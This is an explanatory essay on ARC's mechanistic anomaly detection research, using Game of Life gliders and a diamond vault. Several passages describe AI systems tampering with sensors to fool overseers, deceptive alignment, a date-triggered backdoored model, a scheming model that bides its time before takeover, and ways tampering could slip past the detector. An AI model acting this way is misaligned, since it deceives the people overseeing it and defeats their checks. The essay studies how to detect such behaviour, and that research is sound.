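An acorn is a pattern of seven live cells that spreads chaotically for more than 5,000 steps before it settles, so it would still be growing when ARC's 1,000-step run ended. ARC isn't sure that an acorn can cause an A-B pattern, but uses it as an example because it is simpler than the real next possibility. ARC separately mentions a machine built out of cells that tries to convince the scientists that a glider is present. Such machines can exist in the Game of Life, at least if the sensors are also made of cells and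 so can be interfered with. A random grid could contain one by chance, so these machines account for a tiny part of the correlation between the sensors.

The detector is useless if it relies on the whole list, because every A-B pattern arises in some way, and an argument that includes all the ways will cover coincidences, acorns and fakes as well as gliders. The scientists can't just delete the unwanted items, because the items aren't labeled, and all they have is a long series of deductions about the numbers in a generative model.

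The scientists can begin by describing more exactly what they want explained. On ARC's list, gliders cause about 97.5% of A-B patterns and coincidences about 2.4%. But the correlation is the surplus of A-B patterns over the rate expected if A and B were independent, so coincidences contribute nothing to it. If the scientists ask for an explanation of the correlation, gliders account for about 99.98% of it and acorns for the rest. They can also ask for an explanation of other things they have noticed. For example, A-B patterns may be more common when the sensors are otherwise quiet, which makes sense if the object needs an empty path.

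ARC expects something to remain after all this. It supposes that gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation and acorns 0.01%.

### Setting a threshold

The scientists can use the fact that gliders are by far the main cause. ARC has them choose a threshold, such as 99.9%, and accept an argument as sufficient only if it explains at least that share of the correlation in the training data. With one argument for gliders and one for acorns, there are three possibilities:

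| Argument | Share explained | Sufficient? | Captures an acorn case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gliders only | 99.99% | Yes | No |
| Acorns only | 0.01% | No | Yes |
| Gliders and acorns | 100% | Yes | Yes |

The rough glider argument from earlier would not meet this standard. The correlation amounts to 0.01% − 0.0001% = 0.0099% of steps, and the argument predicts 0.004%, so it explains about 40% of the correlation. Ten thousand runs would contain about a thousand A-B patterns, and a sufficient argument could leave only about one of them unexplained. Such an argument would have to account for ash and for gliders that form after the start, both of which the rough version leaves out.

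Two sufficient arguments remain in the table, and only one of them covers acorns. One way to choose is to take the simpler one. An argument about gliders alone is presumably shorter than one that also describes acorns, and the extra description is not needed to reach 99.9%. ARC originally hoped this approach would work. Christiano and colleagues had suggested in the ELK report that training should prefer a reporter whose answers fit people's expectations for a simple reason. They thought this might work better than penalising computation time, because a direct translator's answers would be consistent because of a few local facts about the predictor. Explaining a human simulator's consistency would take longer, since the explanation would have to account first for the observations and then for what people infer from them.

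The alternative is to consider every sufficient argument and flag the new case if any of them fails to capture it. This rule flags an acorn case, because the argument about gliders alone is sufficient and leaves acorns out. It doesn't flag an ordinary glider, because no argument can reach 99.9% without gliders.

ARC preferred this second rule. It still thought that looking for the simplest argument worked better than the other ways of penalising bad reporters, but it didn't believe the method would always work. The simplest argument may not pick out the intended concept. In some model, the shortest sufficient argument might describe gliders and acorns together, perhaps because a general statement about spreading patterns is shorter than an exact statement about one of them. The simplest-argument rule would then accept acorns as gliders. Under the second rule, an argument about gliders alone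 would be enough to flag the acorns, however long it was.

ARC spells out the logic for the case in which the reasons are separate, so that each instance arises from exactly one of them. Suppose there are N reasons with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. Some of them are bad, such as tampering with the cameras, and nobody knows which. But people have prepared the training data carefully enough to be confident that the bad reasons make up at most a small share ε of the total. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if

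sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).

The rule checks a new case against the plausibly good set of reasons that explains the least of it, and flags the case if that set doesn't explain it. The true set of good reasons makes up at least 1 − ε of the total, so it is one of the plausibly good sets. If a case arises from a bad reason, the true set doesn't explain it, so the rule flags it without anyone having to identify the true set.

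The guarantee depends on the training data. If acorns caused 1% of the correlation, gliders alone would explain only 99% of it. The only sufficient argument would then include both, so acorns would be mistaken for gliders. In the vault example, the training data must contain no hacked cameras, and the model must also assign hacking a probability below ε in the training situations.

The drawback is that the rule also flags harmless mechanisms if they are rare. When the reasons are separate, it flags a case exactly when the reason behind it makes up no more than ε of the total, because dropping that reason still leaves a plausibly good set. ARC describes a glider that hits a piece of debris on the way to B and starts to fall apart, then hits a second piece that happens to restore it. With a threshold of 99.9%, this glider would count only if such double collisions produced more than 0.1% of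 the correlation.

In an extreme case, the rule could flag everything. ARC imagines a model that predicts a stable diamond for a billion equally important reasons, with ε set at one in a billion. Each reason is then small enough to drop, so the detector can't distinguish any of them from tampering. ARC considers this error mild and manageable. People could make ε smaller, if their training data are clean enough, or ask the AI system for a range of plans in which the reasons appear about as often as usual. The rule also needs a limit on how finely an argument may divide one reason into special cases, since a fine enough division would make every reason small enough to drop.

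When choosing plans for the vault, it is safer to flag a good plan by mistake than to pass a bad one. If the rule flags a plan that would have protected the diamond, the owner can choose another, whereas a plan that passes by mistake may lose the diamond. However, the rule doesn't distinguish a fake from a real glider with an unusual history, such as one from a glider gun.

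## Why is a glider from a glider gun rejected, and can two sensors fix that?

Suppose a glider gun has formed by chance on the diagonal, 40 cells before sensor A, and sends a glider towards the sensors every 30 steps. One of its gliders leaves at step 240, crosses A at step 400 and crosses B at step 500. Anyone who could see the grid would call it a glider, but ARC's detector rejects it. ARC raises this as an objection to its own method.

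### The premise that fails

The argument that explains A-B patterns in the training data has three steps, and the program checks each one against the record of the run:

| Step in the argument | In the run with the gun |
|---|---|
| The starting grid contains a glider on the diagonal, heading for A. | False |
| Every cell that the glider meets is empty. | True from the gun onwards |
| The rules carry the glider over A and, 100 steps later, over B. | True |

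A glider covers 100 cells in 400 steps, so the program looks for one 100 cells before A in the starting grid. The gun's glider had not formed yet, so the program finds nothing there, and the argument fails to capture the pattern. The detector flags the glider because of how it formed, 160 steps before it reached A, even though its trip from A to B was ordinary.

A more complete argument would not help, because ARC's rule flags the gun's glider if even one argument reaches the 99.9% threshold without covering guns. An argument can do this because guns hardly ever form from random cells and so account for a tiny share of the correlation.

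ARC considers this a reasonable result for an anomaly detector, since a gun is unusual. But the scientists wanted a glider detector, and if they used this one to count gliders, they would miss every glider that a gun produced.

### Why the scientists may have no labelled guns

If the scientists had some A-B patterns that they knew came from guns, they could accept only arguments that also covered those cases. An argument limited to random origins would no longer qualify, and the detector would stop flagging guns.

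ARC thinks the scientists may have no way to get such labels. Guns might occur only in worlds that contain complex AI systems, and those systems could also tamper with the sensors in ways that fool the scientists. The scientists see two streams of bits, and a good fake produces the same bits as a gun's glider. If they mistook a fake for a gun and added it to the training data, every argument they later accepted would have to capture that kind of fake, and the detector would accept such fakes.

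Correct labels would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the scientists obtained some real examples of gliders from guns, then found a glider that formed in a third way. An argument that covered only random gliders and guns would be enough to explain the labeled cases, but it would not capture the new glider, so the detector would flag it. To prevent this, the scientists would need labeled examples of every way a glider can form.

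### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC described the same difficulty for the diamond in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published on 25 November 2022, a few days before the glider post. Mechanistic anomaly detection extends the older idea of anomaly detection. Mark Xu, who developed the mechanistic version with Christiano at ARC, explains the older idea in an interview with Filan (2023) using the example of a widget factory. The factory might reject any widget that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Nobody has to know what a bad widget looks like, as long as the average widget is good.

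Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this to the way a model produces its output. ARC starts with a function f that assigns a number to each input. For example, f could be 1 if the model predicts that the diamond will look safe and 0 if it doesn't. The average of f over the training data is E[f]. Given a new input x\*, the task is to find how much of the difference

f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in the training data, and how much comes from new ones. If the diamond looks safe in half of the training cases and again in the new one, the difference is 0.5. The detector should accept the new case if the usual mechanisms account for that 0.5.

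In one of ARC's examples, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the picture does not change. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation no longer applies after the swap, when the picture stays the same because the robber studied the diamond's appearance and built the fake to match.

Xu gives an example in which the anomaly is in the model's own reasoning. Suppose a model checks the date before it acts, and behaves well before day 50 and disastrously from then on. Training covers only the first 40 days, so an explanation of its good behaviour has to include that the check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, the explanation fails, and the detector flags the case before anyone knows what the model will do. But the detector might also flag a harmless model in 2024,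 just because that model has never seen a date later than 2023. The gun's glider is a false alarm of this kind, because every glider in training formed from random cells and this one came from a gun.

For the diamond, ARC lists the ways in which it can appear safe:

- Nobody tries to steal it.
- Somebody tries, and a clever defence stops them.
- Somebody tampers with the sensors.

ARC believes its detector could probably tell tampering from a successful defence. But the detector might also pick up the difference between a successful defence and a night with no robbery attempt. If the training data contain only such nights, it may flag a new and effective defence as readily as tampering.

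### Would a detector of the unfamiliar be useful?

ARC gives two reasons to want such a detector despite this problem. First, an AI system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people. It might propose plans that no human could follow, and the detector would accept them as long as the diamond appeared on camera in the usual way. Second, the detector might catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal. For that purpose, people could stop the system whenever it did something unfamiliar and examine the case themselves, though stopping it could sometimes be dangerous.

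The case is strongest when new situations resemble the training data. Xu considers a model that does something terrible once in a billion runs, with every run drawn from the same distribution. With a million clean runs, people can flag any mechanism that did not appear in them. They should get false alarms in about one run in a million, because a harmless mechanism much more common than that would probably have appeared already. They can lower the rate further by collecting more runs and training again.

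This reasoning doesn't cover new kinds of situations. Xu hopes that the model would still use familiar mechanisms in many of them. For example, a model that has learned to add will use the same procedure on numbers larger than any it has seen, so adding them should not cause an alarm. Filan objects that a description general enough to cover every useful response might also cover harmful ones. If someone learns chess after other board games, their reasoning is the same as before only when described very abstractly. At that level of abstraction, a system that always waits until it can take over is also doing the same thing on the day it takes over.

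People at ARC disagreed about how common false alarms would be. A former ARC researcher, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, expects one whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish, such as a battle between swarms of tiny robots. The former researcher doubts the disagreement is meaningful, because nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could count. The detectors built so far don't settle the question. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, found none that worked across all the models and tasks they tried.

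False alarms matter most when no familiar plan will protect the diamond. If a robber finds a new way into the vault that the familiar defences can't stop, every plan that would save the diamond is unfamiliar, and the detector will flag all of them.

Vaniver, a commenter on ARC's post, thinks most of the important cases look like this. Someone who wants a safe cure for a cancer can't require it to work "for the normal reason", because no earlier cure exists for comparison. Vaniver adds that there may still be a normal reason why a patient looks healthy. Christiano agrees, replying that people want the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason but don't need the patient to stay healthy for the normal reason.

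Xu describes the same goal for the diamond. Filan asks about a case where the devil appears and the AI can protect the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu accepts that winning the game is probably a different mechanism from building a wall. He wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but to be in the room "for any reason". The detector should therefore check only the last part of the causal chain. It is hard to specify where that part begins without already having a definition of "diamond".

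### The latest common cause

ARC sees no way to do this with a single sensor. A glider's formation, flight and arrival at the sensor all lie on one causal chain. A phrase such as "the normal reason why this sensor fires" applies to the whole chain without singling out any part.

Two sensors provide more information because their causal chains overlap only in part. If we trace B's firing backwards, we reach the glider between the sensors, then the glider at A, then whatever produced the glider. If we trace A's firing backwards, we reach the glider at A and then its origin. The two chains meet at the glider. The gun is also a common cause of both readings, but an earlier one, so ARC proposes to identify gliders as the latest common cause of the two readings.

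In the vault, the sensors could be a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if a clever defence stops a robber, the diamond is safe and so shows up on both sensors. These two histories begin differently, but in both of them the sensors show the diamond because it is safe. When a robber tampers with both sensors, they show the diamond because of the tampering.

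ARC uses two sensors because that is the simplest case that works. Real observers would know many more relationships. For example, they could photograph a diamond from several angles, weigh it, and check that it looks the same from one minute to the next. Each additional relationship would narrow down which part of the causal chain they meant.

### The test

To identify the latest common cause without knowing what it is, ARC adds two conditions to its search for arguments. Let x be the new case, π (pi) an argument, and ε the share of the training correlation that an argument may leave unexplained, such as 0.1%. The repaired rule, in which (ii) and (iii) are the new conditions, is:

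```
Flag x if there is an argument π such that
    (i)   π explains at least 1 − ε of the A-B correlation in training,
    (ii)  π captures the firing of A in x,
    (iii) π captures the firing of B in x,
    and π does not capture the A-B pattern in x.
```

With share(π) for the part of the training correlation that π explains, and cap(π, E, x) for "π captures event E in case x", the repaired rule becomes

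flag(x) ⇔ ∃π: share(π) ≥ 1 − ε ∧ cap(π, A, x) ∧ cap(π, B, x) ∧ ¬cap(π, AB, x).

The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The original rule raised an alarm for a glider from a gun because of an argument that described only gliders from familiar origins. That argument gives no reason for A to fire in this run, so it fails condition (ii) and can no longer cause an alarm.

An argument that meets conditions (ii) and (iii) has to include a claim about this particular run. ARC hopes that any argument for B's firing would have to establish that a glider passes through A and meets no debris on the way to B, which in this run means describing how the gun produced the glider. ARC also hopes that any argument that meets condition (i) has to include the general rule that if a glider passes through A and meets no debris, an A-B pattern follows. Together, the claim and the rule imply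 the A-B pattern in this run. If both hopes hold, no argument can meet all three conditions and miss the pattern, so the detector doesn't flag the run.

The glider's origin can now differ between the training data and the new case, because conditions (ii) and (iii) allow an argument to add a new origin. But its trip from A to B has to be the same, because the explanation of the correlation has to come from training.

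This depends on which arguments count. A program could show that B fires by running the whole grid and checking the cell, without grouping five cells into a glider. If that counted as an argument for conditions (ii) and (iii), it could capture each firing without connecting the two, and the detector would flag the gun's glider again.

The repaired rule can only remove alarms, because any argument that meets its conditions also triggers the original rule. It therefore misses every fake that the original missed, and its extra conditions might let through some fakes that the original would have caught.

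### Three cases

ARC expects the following results for a gun's glider and for two unrelated gliders. The entry for the machine is inferred from how ARC treats acorns and robbers.

| New case | Latest common cause | Flagged by the repaired rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A glider from a gun crosses A and then B | The glider | No |
| One glider crosses A, and an unrelated one crosses B | None | Yes |
| One machine sets off A and then B | The machine | Yes, if an argument may leave out the machine's part in the correlation |

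Suppose one glider crosses A at step 400 on its way to somewhere else, and another comes from the side and crosses B at step 500. An argument can use the usual rule about gliders to explain the training correlation. It can describe the first glider to explain why A fired, and the second to explain why B fired. The usual rule is about a glider that travels from A to B, so it doesn't apply to either glider. The argument therefore meets all three conditions without capturing an A-B pattern, and the detector flags the case.

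If A fires at step 400 and B fires at step 500, it follows logically that an A-B pattern has occurred. Yet the detector works only if an argument can capture both firings without capturing the pattern they make up. Xu admits in his interview with Filan that this "sounds absurd" and then explains why it might not be.

His example has a camera and a scale, and a diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the readings were independent, both sensors would report a diamond in 25% of cases, but they do so in 50% because the diamond causes both readings. Suppose noise also makes each sensor wrongly report a diamond in one in 1,000 of the cases without one. Both are then wrong together in one in a million of those cases. An explanation of why the sensors agree can leave out this coincidence and still account for far more than 99.9% of the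 agreement.

Suppose an AI system removes the diamond and manipulates the noise in both sensors so that they still report a diamond. An argument can include both "noise turned the camera on" and "noise turned the scale on" but leave out the step that combines them, because it can explain the training data without that step. When a diamond is present, however, every argument needs the corresponding step, "the diamond turns both sensors on", to explain the training data.

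ARC therefore needs an argument about a gun's glider to include applying the general rule to that glider, even though its origin is new. It also needs to allow an argument about two unrelated gliders that doesn't combine the two firings. If arguments automatically included every logical consequence of their steps, conditions (ii) and (iii) would always yield the A-B pattern, and the repaired rule would never flag anything.

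A single machine is a harder case, because it really is a common cause. Suppose it sits between the sensors and makes cell A come alive at step 400 and cell B at step 500, with no glider travelling between them. If we relied only on the phrase "latest common cause", we would mistake the machine for a glider.

The formal test should do better, because condition (i) ties the common cause to the training data. ARC says as much about acorns, the spreading patterns that might set off both sensors: an argument could cover each firing separately without arguing for an A-B pattern. ARC's vault example includes a robber who tampers with both the camera and the pressure plate, which has the same structure as the machine. ARC breaks the explanation into links, some for individual readings and some for the covariance, a measure of how far the two readings vary together:

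| Link in the explanation | Can an argument leave it out? |
|---|---|
| Clever defence → diamond safe | No, if a clever defence saved the diamond in the new case |
| Diamond safe → camera looks good | No, if that is why the camera looks good in the new case |
| Diamond safe → pressure plate looks good | No, if that is why the plate looks good in the new case |
| Variation in whether the diamond is safe → covariance of camera and plate | No, because it explains the training data |
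| Robber tampers → camera looks good | No, if the robber tampered with the camera in the new case |
| Robber tampers → pressure plate looks good | No, if the robber tampered with the plate in the new case |
| Variation in whether a robber tampers → covariance of camera and plate | Yes, because tampering is very rare in training |

An argument that leaves out the last link can explain why each sensor looks good after the robbery without explaining their correlation, so the detector flags the robbery. It should flag the machine too, because an argument can include "the machine sets off A" and "the machine sets off B" but leave out what such machines contribute to the covariance.

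As with acorns, this analysis assumes that machines caused at most ε of the correlation in training. It also assumes that an argument can leave out the link to the covariance while keeping the links to the individual sensors. That is less likely to hold for a machine that sets off A, waits for A to fire, and then uses that event to trigger B. Any explanation of why B fired would have to include the fact that A fired, which comes close to describing an A-B pattern. Whether the detector flags this machine depends on details that ARC hasn't settled.

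If the machine instead builds a glider just before A and releases it, the glider travels to B just as gliders did in training, so the detector should accept it. Such a machine is in effect a glider gun, even if somebody built it to deceive the scientists.

### Doubts about the repair

ARC writes that it is "just not sure" the proposal will work, and that it can't evaluate the proposal properly while its account of heuristic arguments is still informal. It is not even clear what it means for an argument to capture a correlation in a single case. Whether the proposal works matters because ARC accepts that a detector that rejects unusual gliders would not solve ELK. ARC says it has mostly set aside the vault version of the idea until it knows in detail how explanations work.

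ARC later considered another way to use several sensors. The former ARC researcher describes it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* and sees the 2022 proposal as its precursor. It relies on the fact that half-finished tampering can make sensors disagree. Suppose a plan would put fake pictures on two cameras. If only one camera were faked, it would show the diamond while the other showed an empty pedestal. Removing part of an honest plan to defend the diamond might let the robber escape with it, but both cameras would show the theft. People could therefore use the predictor to forecast the readings for different subsets of the planned actions, and reject the plan if any subset made the sensors disagree.

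The former researcher finds the idea clever but has several objections. Nobody knows a principled way to remove parts of a plan that people can't read. The number of subsets also grows exponentially with the number of actions. Forty actions have about a trillion subsets, although an efficient search might avoid checking them all. An AI system could also hire people to tamper with the cameras, and removing part of that plan would probably not make the cameras disagree. Finally, if a robber tries to tamper with the cameras while an honest system defends them, removing half of the system's actions could leave half of the cameras unprotected. The cameras would then disagree, and the detector would reject an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this last weakness and had no solution.

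That account may no longer describe ARC's plans. In a more recent post, an ARC researcher says that earlier public descriptions of ARC's work leave out much of what ARC now considers central.

Disagreement between sensors would also be a poor sign of a fake glider. In one small test that ARC suggests, a good plan clears the debris between two sensors and then sends a glider along the diagonal. Without that first step, the glider crosses A and may hit debris before it reaches B. In the original example, B follows A only about one time in ten, so a reading from A without one from B is normal.

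### Objections to the underlying idea

Some comments on ARC's November 2022 post apply to both the original detector and the repair. Ramana Kumar points out that the normal explanation describes the model's computation, and that the model's concepts may not match human ones. Some group of circuits might behave like a belief that objects stay where they are, but only on the training data. In an unfamiliar case, the same circuits could predict a safe-looking diamond even after the real one was gone. The explanation would still apply, so the detector would not raise an alarm.

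Christiano replies that one such explanation would be harmless as long as some other sufficient argument fails to capture the new prediction. He will assume the model's picture of the world is as strange as Kumar likes, but he asks for a concrete example, starting with what actually happens to the diamond. He could not find one and tentatively believes that none exists. He worries less about a model whose predictions are wrong, because people could correct it with more training.

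This reply is weaker for the repaired rule than for the original, because the repair discards arguments that don't capture the individual readings in the new case. That leaves fewer arguments that could reveal a mismatch between the model's concepts and ours.

Vikrant Varma suggests that deceptive reasoning might be part of the normal explanation if a model reasons that way throughout training. Christiano's answer resembles Xu's example of the date check. If the model considers whether to tell the truth in every training case and always decides to, an argument can replace this deliberation with the fixed answer "tell the truth". That argument still explains the training data, but it fails when the model decides to lie. The former ARC researcher remains doubtful in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A scheming model might always do whatever helps it gain power, both in training and afterwards,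 and might already have carried out small acts of sabotage unnoticed. Its betrayal would then have the same reason as its behavior in training.

Kumar also argues that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that "knows" the diamond is gone while the normal explanation of its prediction still applies. But if the model knows this, Kumar says, the normal explanation doesn't apply, so no counterexample is possible. He suspects that ARC has merely defined knowledge in terms of explanations and declared the problem solved.

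Christiano disagrees. He suggests looking for a model that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms even though no heuristic argument separates them. To avoid the word "know", people could look instead for a trained model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors, where no argument distinguishes the tampering from the normal case. If ARC finds a working definition of an explanation, people can also test the detector on real models with hidden triggers or tampered sensors. He thinks it is more accurate to call the approach a three-step plan whose last step is hard to judge until the result of the first is known. If the approach fails, he thinks the most likely reasons are that nobody can define an explanation precisely enough or that nobody can find explanations for the behaviour that matters.

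## Can "this argument explains this case" be made precise and computed?

ARC's original and repaired rules for flagging a case both depend on whether an argument "explains" 99.9% of the correlation in training and whether it "captures" what happens in one new run. Neither word has an exact meaning yet. For the glider, it was enough to check that five cells appeared and that their path was clear. ARC wants a test that a computer can apply to an argument no person has read.

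*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, by Christiano, Xu and their colleague Eric Neyman, describes what a theory of such arguments would have to do. Filan introduces it as an attempt to formalise what a mechanism is, in the hope that this will lead to a mathematical definition of "mechanistic anomaly".

### A program that always makes a guess

A proof checker takes a claim and a supposed proof, then accepts the claim, rejects it, or reports that the proof doesn't work. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity X and any number of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a number, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). With no arguments, it returns a default guess. It has to accept several arguments together because a later one can overturn an earlier one, whereas a single proof is enough to establish or refute a claim.

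Prime numbers show how this works. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true with probability 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for pairs x and x + 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A good estimator would start with the wrong estimate and replace it once given the fact about even numbers.

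Christiano, Neyman and Xu want an estimator to meet six conditions:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up: Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y).
- If somebody can prove that X is never negative, some argument keeps the estimate of X from falling below zero.
- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument links X and Y, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y).

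They knew of no estimator that met all six, and simple candidates are easy to rule out. Suppose that A and B are each either 0 or 1, and that nothing more can be proved about them. An estimator that takes the midpoint between the provable lower and upper bounds gives ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

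### A covariance that starts at zero

The most developed candidate in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* is cumulant propagation, which applies to any calculation built from additions and multiplications. The method goes through the calculation in order and estimates the mean of each intermediate value. An argument is a list of relationships between values that the method should also track, and it treats all others as zero.

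For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The calculation forms u = z₁ + z₂ and v = 1 + z₂, then multiplies them. The mean of u is 0 and the mean of v is 1, so without an argument the program estimates the mean of uv as 0 × 1 = 0. This is wrong, because z₂ contributes to both u and v. The exact rule for a product is

E[uv] = E[u]E[v] + Cov(u, v),

and the program has assumed that the covariance is zero. An argument corrects this by listing three pairs to track:

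```
Cov(z₂, z₂)            = 1
Cov(z₂, 1 + z₂)        = 1
Cov(z₁ + z₂, 1 + z₂)   = 1
```

The program computes each line from the one before. The estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is exactly right. If the argument leaves out the middle line, the program puts a zero there, so the last line also becomes zero and the estimate goes back to 0. The variable z₂ is the common element here, as the glider is for the two sensors.

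Cumulants extend covariance to larger groups of values. For three of them, the cumulant is whatever remains of the average product after the means and the pairs have made their contributions:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

No pair of cells identifies a glider, so an argument about gliders would probably have to involve groups of five or more cells. A ten-by-ten patch contains about 75 million groups of five. The program can't track them all, so the argument has to specify the few that matter.

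Treating everything else as zero can produce impossible results. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the program tracks Cov(X, Y) = 0.9 and Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9 but not Cov(X, Z). Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. Christiano, Neyman and Xu can make this repair for pairs, but for larger groups they know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. They report a related fault in calculations with yes-or-no values, where cumulant propagation can give probabilities below 0 or above 1. The Game of Life is a calculation of this kind. An argument might therefore appear to explain 130% of the correlation between the sensors, and a 99.9% threshold would mean little.

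A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with no reason to expect one value over the other. The default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2. Someone trying to mislead could work through a long sum and report only the positive terms. Christiano, Neyman and Xu think the estimates remain reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments, and that the worst failures affect only badly behaved quantities. But ARC's flagging rule selects arguments, and its search might find one that reaches 99.9% by counting only favourable terms.

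### One run has no correlation

The glider proposal has a specific difficulty that even a perfect estimator would not remove. The repaired rule depends on whether an argument captures the A-B correlation in a single new case, but a correlation is a property of many runs. One case gives only two readings, both 1, and a correlation can't be computed from them.

The definition of covariance offers a way to start, because a covariance is an average:

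Cov(A, B) = average of (A − mean of A) × (B − mean of B).

Each case contributes one product to the average. When both sensors fire, the product is (1 − 0.001)², or about 0.998. This product is the same for a glider, a coincidence and a fake, so the test has to depend on how the calculation produced the two readings.

ARC thinks that cumulant propagation can make sense of a correlation in one case, though it doesn't know how far the idea extends to other kinds of argument. It doesn't spell out the method, but the small example suggests one possibility. There, the product for a single run is

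u × (v − 1) = (z₁ + z₂) × z₂ = z₂² + z₁z₂.

The argument links u and v through z₂, so it accounts for the z₂² part. The z₁z₂ part averages zero over many runs, and an explanation of the covariance doesn't need it. Two runs can give the same product for different reasons:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| z₂ | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Part from the shared cause, z₂² | 1.44 | 0.25 |
| Part from coincidence, z₁z₂ | 0.06 | 1.25 |
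| Product | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The argument accounts for 96% of the product in the first run and 17% in the second. The second run resembles the case of two unrelated gliders, in which both sensors fire but the usual link between them contributes little.

The outlier test in the talk *Heuristic Arguments* judges a single case by checking features, such as the product of three activations in a neural network, for unusual values. The test is easier to compute than a full division into parts, but a feature can be unusually large even when the reason for the output hasn't changed.

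The division was easy in the example because the calculation had only three operations. A simulation that runs for 1,000 steps repeatedly multiplies and adds the same values, and nobody has shown that its terms separate as easily. None of the six conditions for an estimator concerns single cases. ARC was tentatively optimistic about capture but warned that it might be a major extra requirement.

The result also depends on which fact the scientists want explained. ARC imagines machinery that travels ahead of a glider and clears away the debris. If the scientists ask why A-B patterns are common, the explanation includes how paths normally come to be empty, but here the machinery cleared the path. If they ask why B fires exactly 100 steps after A, the explanation is the glider's speed, which the machinery hasn't changed. ARC thinks the detector is more likely to accept this glider if the scientists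 ask about the delay.

### Four irrelevant cells

The flagging rule considers every argument that explains enough of the correlation, and this creates a problem even if "explain" and "capture" have exact definitions. Suppose that an ordinary glider crosses both sensors in a new run. A tenth of the cells in the large starting grid are alive, so we can easily find four live cells far from the diagonal. Let X be the fact that these four particular cells start alive. X is true in only 0.1⁴ of training runs, or 0.01%. We can now split the glider argument in two:

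- X is false, and a glider travels from A to B.
- X is true, and a glider travels from A to B.

The first half alone explains 99.99% of the correlation, which is more than enough. It doesn't capture the new run, because X is true there. The rule therefore flags an ordinary glider because of four unrelated cells. Every run has four such cells, so the rule flags every run.

The two conditions ARC added for glider guns don't obviously help. An argument can still describe why A fired and why B fired in the new run while limiting the general rule about gliders to runs where X is false.

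Ordinary logic allows this kind of splitting. You can prove that Y is common by proving that X is common and that X implies Y, even if the second proof never uses X. Choosing the simplest argument would probably prevent this, since including X only makes the argument longer, but ARC was not pursuing that approach. It instead suggests two changes to the theory that it considers plausible.

One approach is to ignore assumptions that an argument never uses. The half of the argument that assumes X is false follows the glider along the diagonal without referring to the four distant cells. The same steps work when X is true, so ARC hopes to count the argument as capturing the new run.

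It doesn't deal with conditions that the argument does use. The glider's starting place is one, because it determines which cells the glider crosses and when. In a run of 1,000 steps, a glider can reach A at any of about 900 steps and still reach B in time. On a given track, each arrival time requires a different starting place or shape, and several parallel tracks cross both sensors. If all these starts contributed about equally, each would account for less than 0.1% of the correlation. An argument could then leave out the one start that occurs in the new run and still explain more than 99.9% of the correlation.

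ARC's other suggestion is to find a single argument that explains the training data, and then consider only the arguments that result from removing parts of it. If the original argument never mentions the four cells, no part of it does either, so this would also prevent the irrelevant split. The detector could still remove a part about acorns. But the result would depend heavily on which argument the search found first. If that argument covered gliders and acorns in one general statement, there would be no separate part about acorns to remove.

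The problem of different starting places also arises in cumulant propagation, where an argument is a list of relationships to track and removing a part means deleting entries from the list. Each cell at each step is a separate value in the calculation, so gliders with different starts would need different entries. Deleting the entries for one start would leave an argument that still passed the threshold. To prevent this, an argument would need to include one general statement, covering the whole diagonal, that a glider keeps moving if its path is clear. That statement is true because the rules are the same everywhere on the grid. But the 2022 version of cumulant propagation takes only lists of particular values, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu deliberately began with arguments that contain no general statements.

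### Finding the argument in the first place

All of this assumes that someone has an argument to test. Christiano, whom ARC now lists as its executive director, describes ARC's work as a bet that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, and a second bet that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the computation, so developers could train an explanation alongside a model with modest extra resources.

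Mathematics gives some support to the first bet. Christiano, Neyman and Xu took a random sample from Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they judged the arguments themselves and had no formal standard. The Hadamard conjecture may be an exception. Under this conjecture, for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians mostly believe it, but people at ARC looked for a simple reason why it would be true and couldn't find one.

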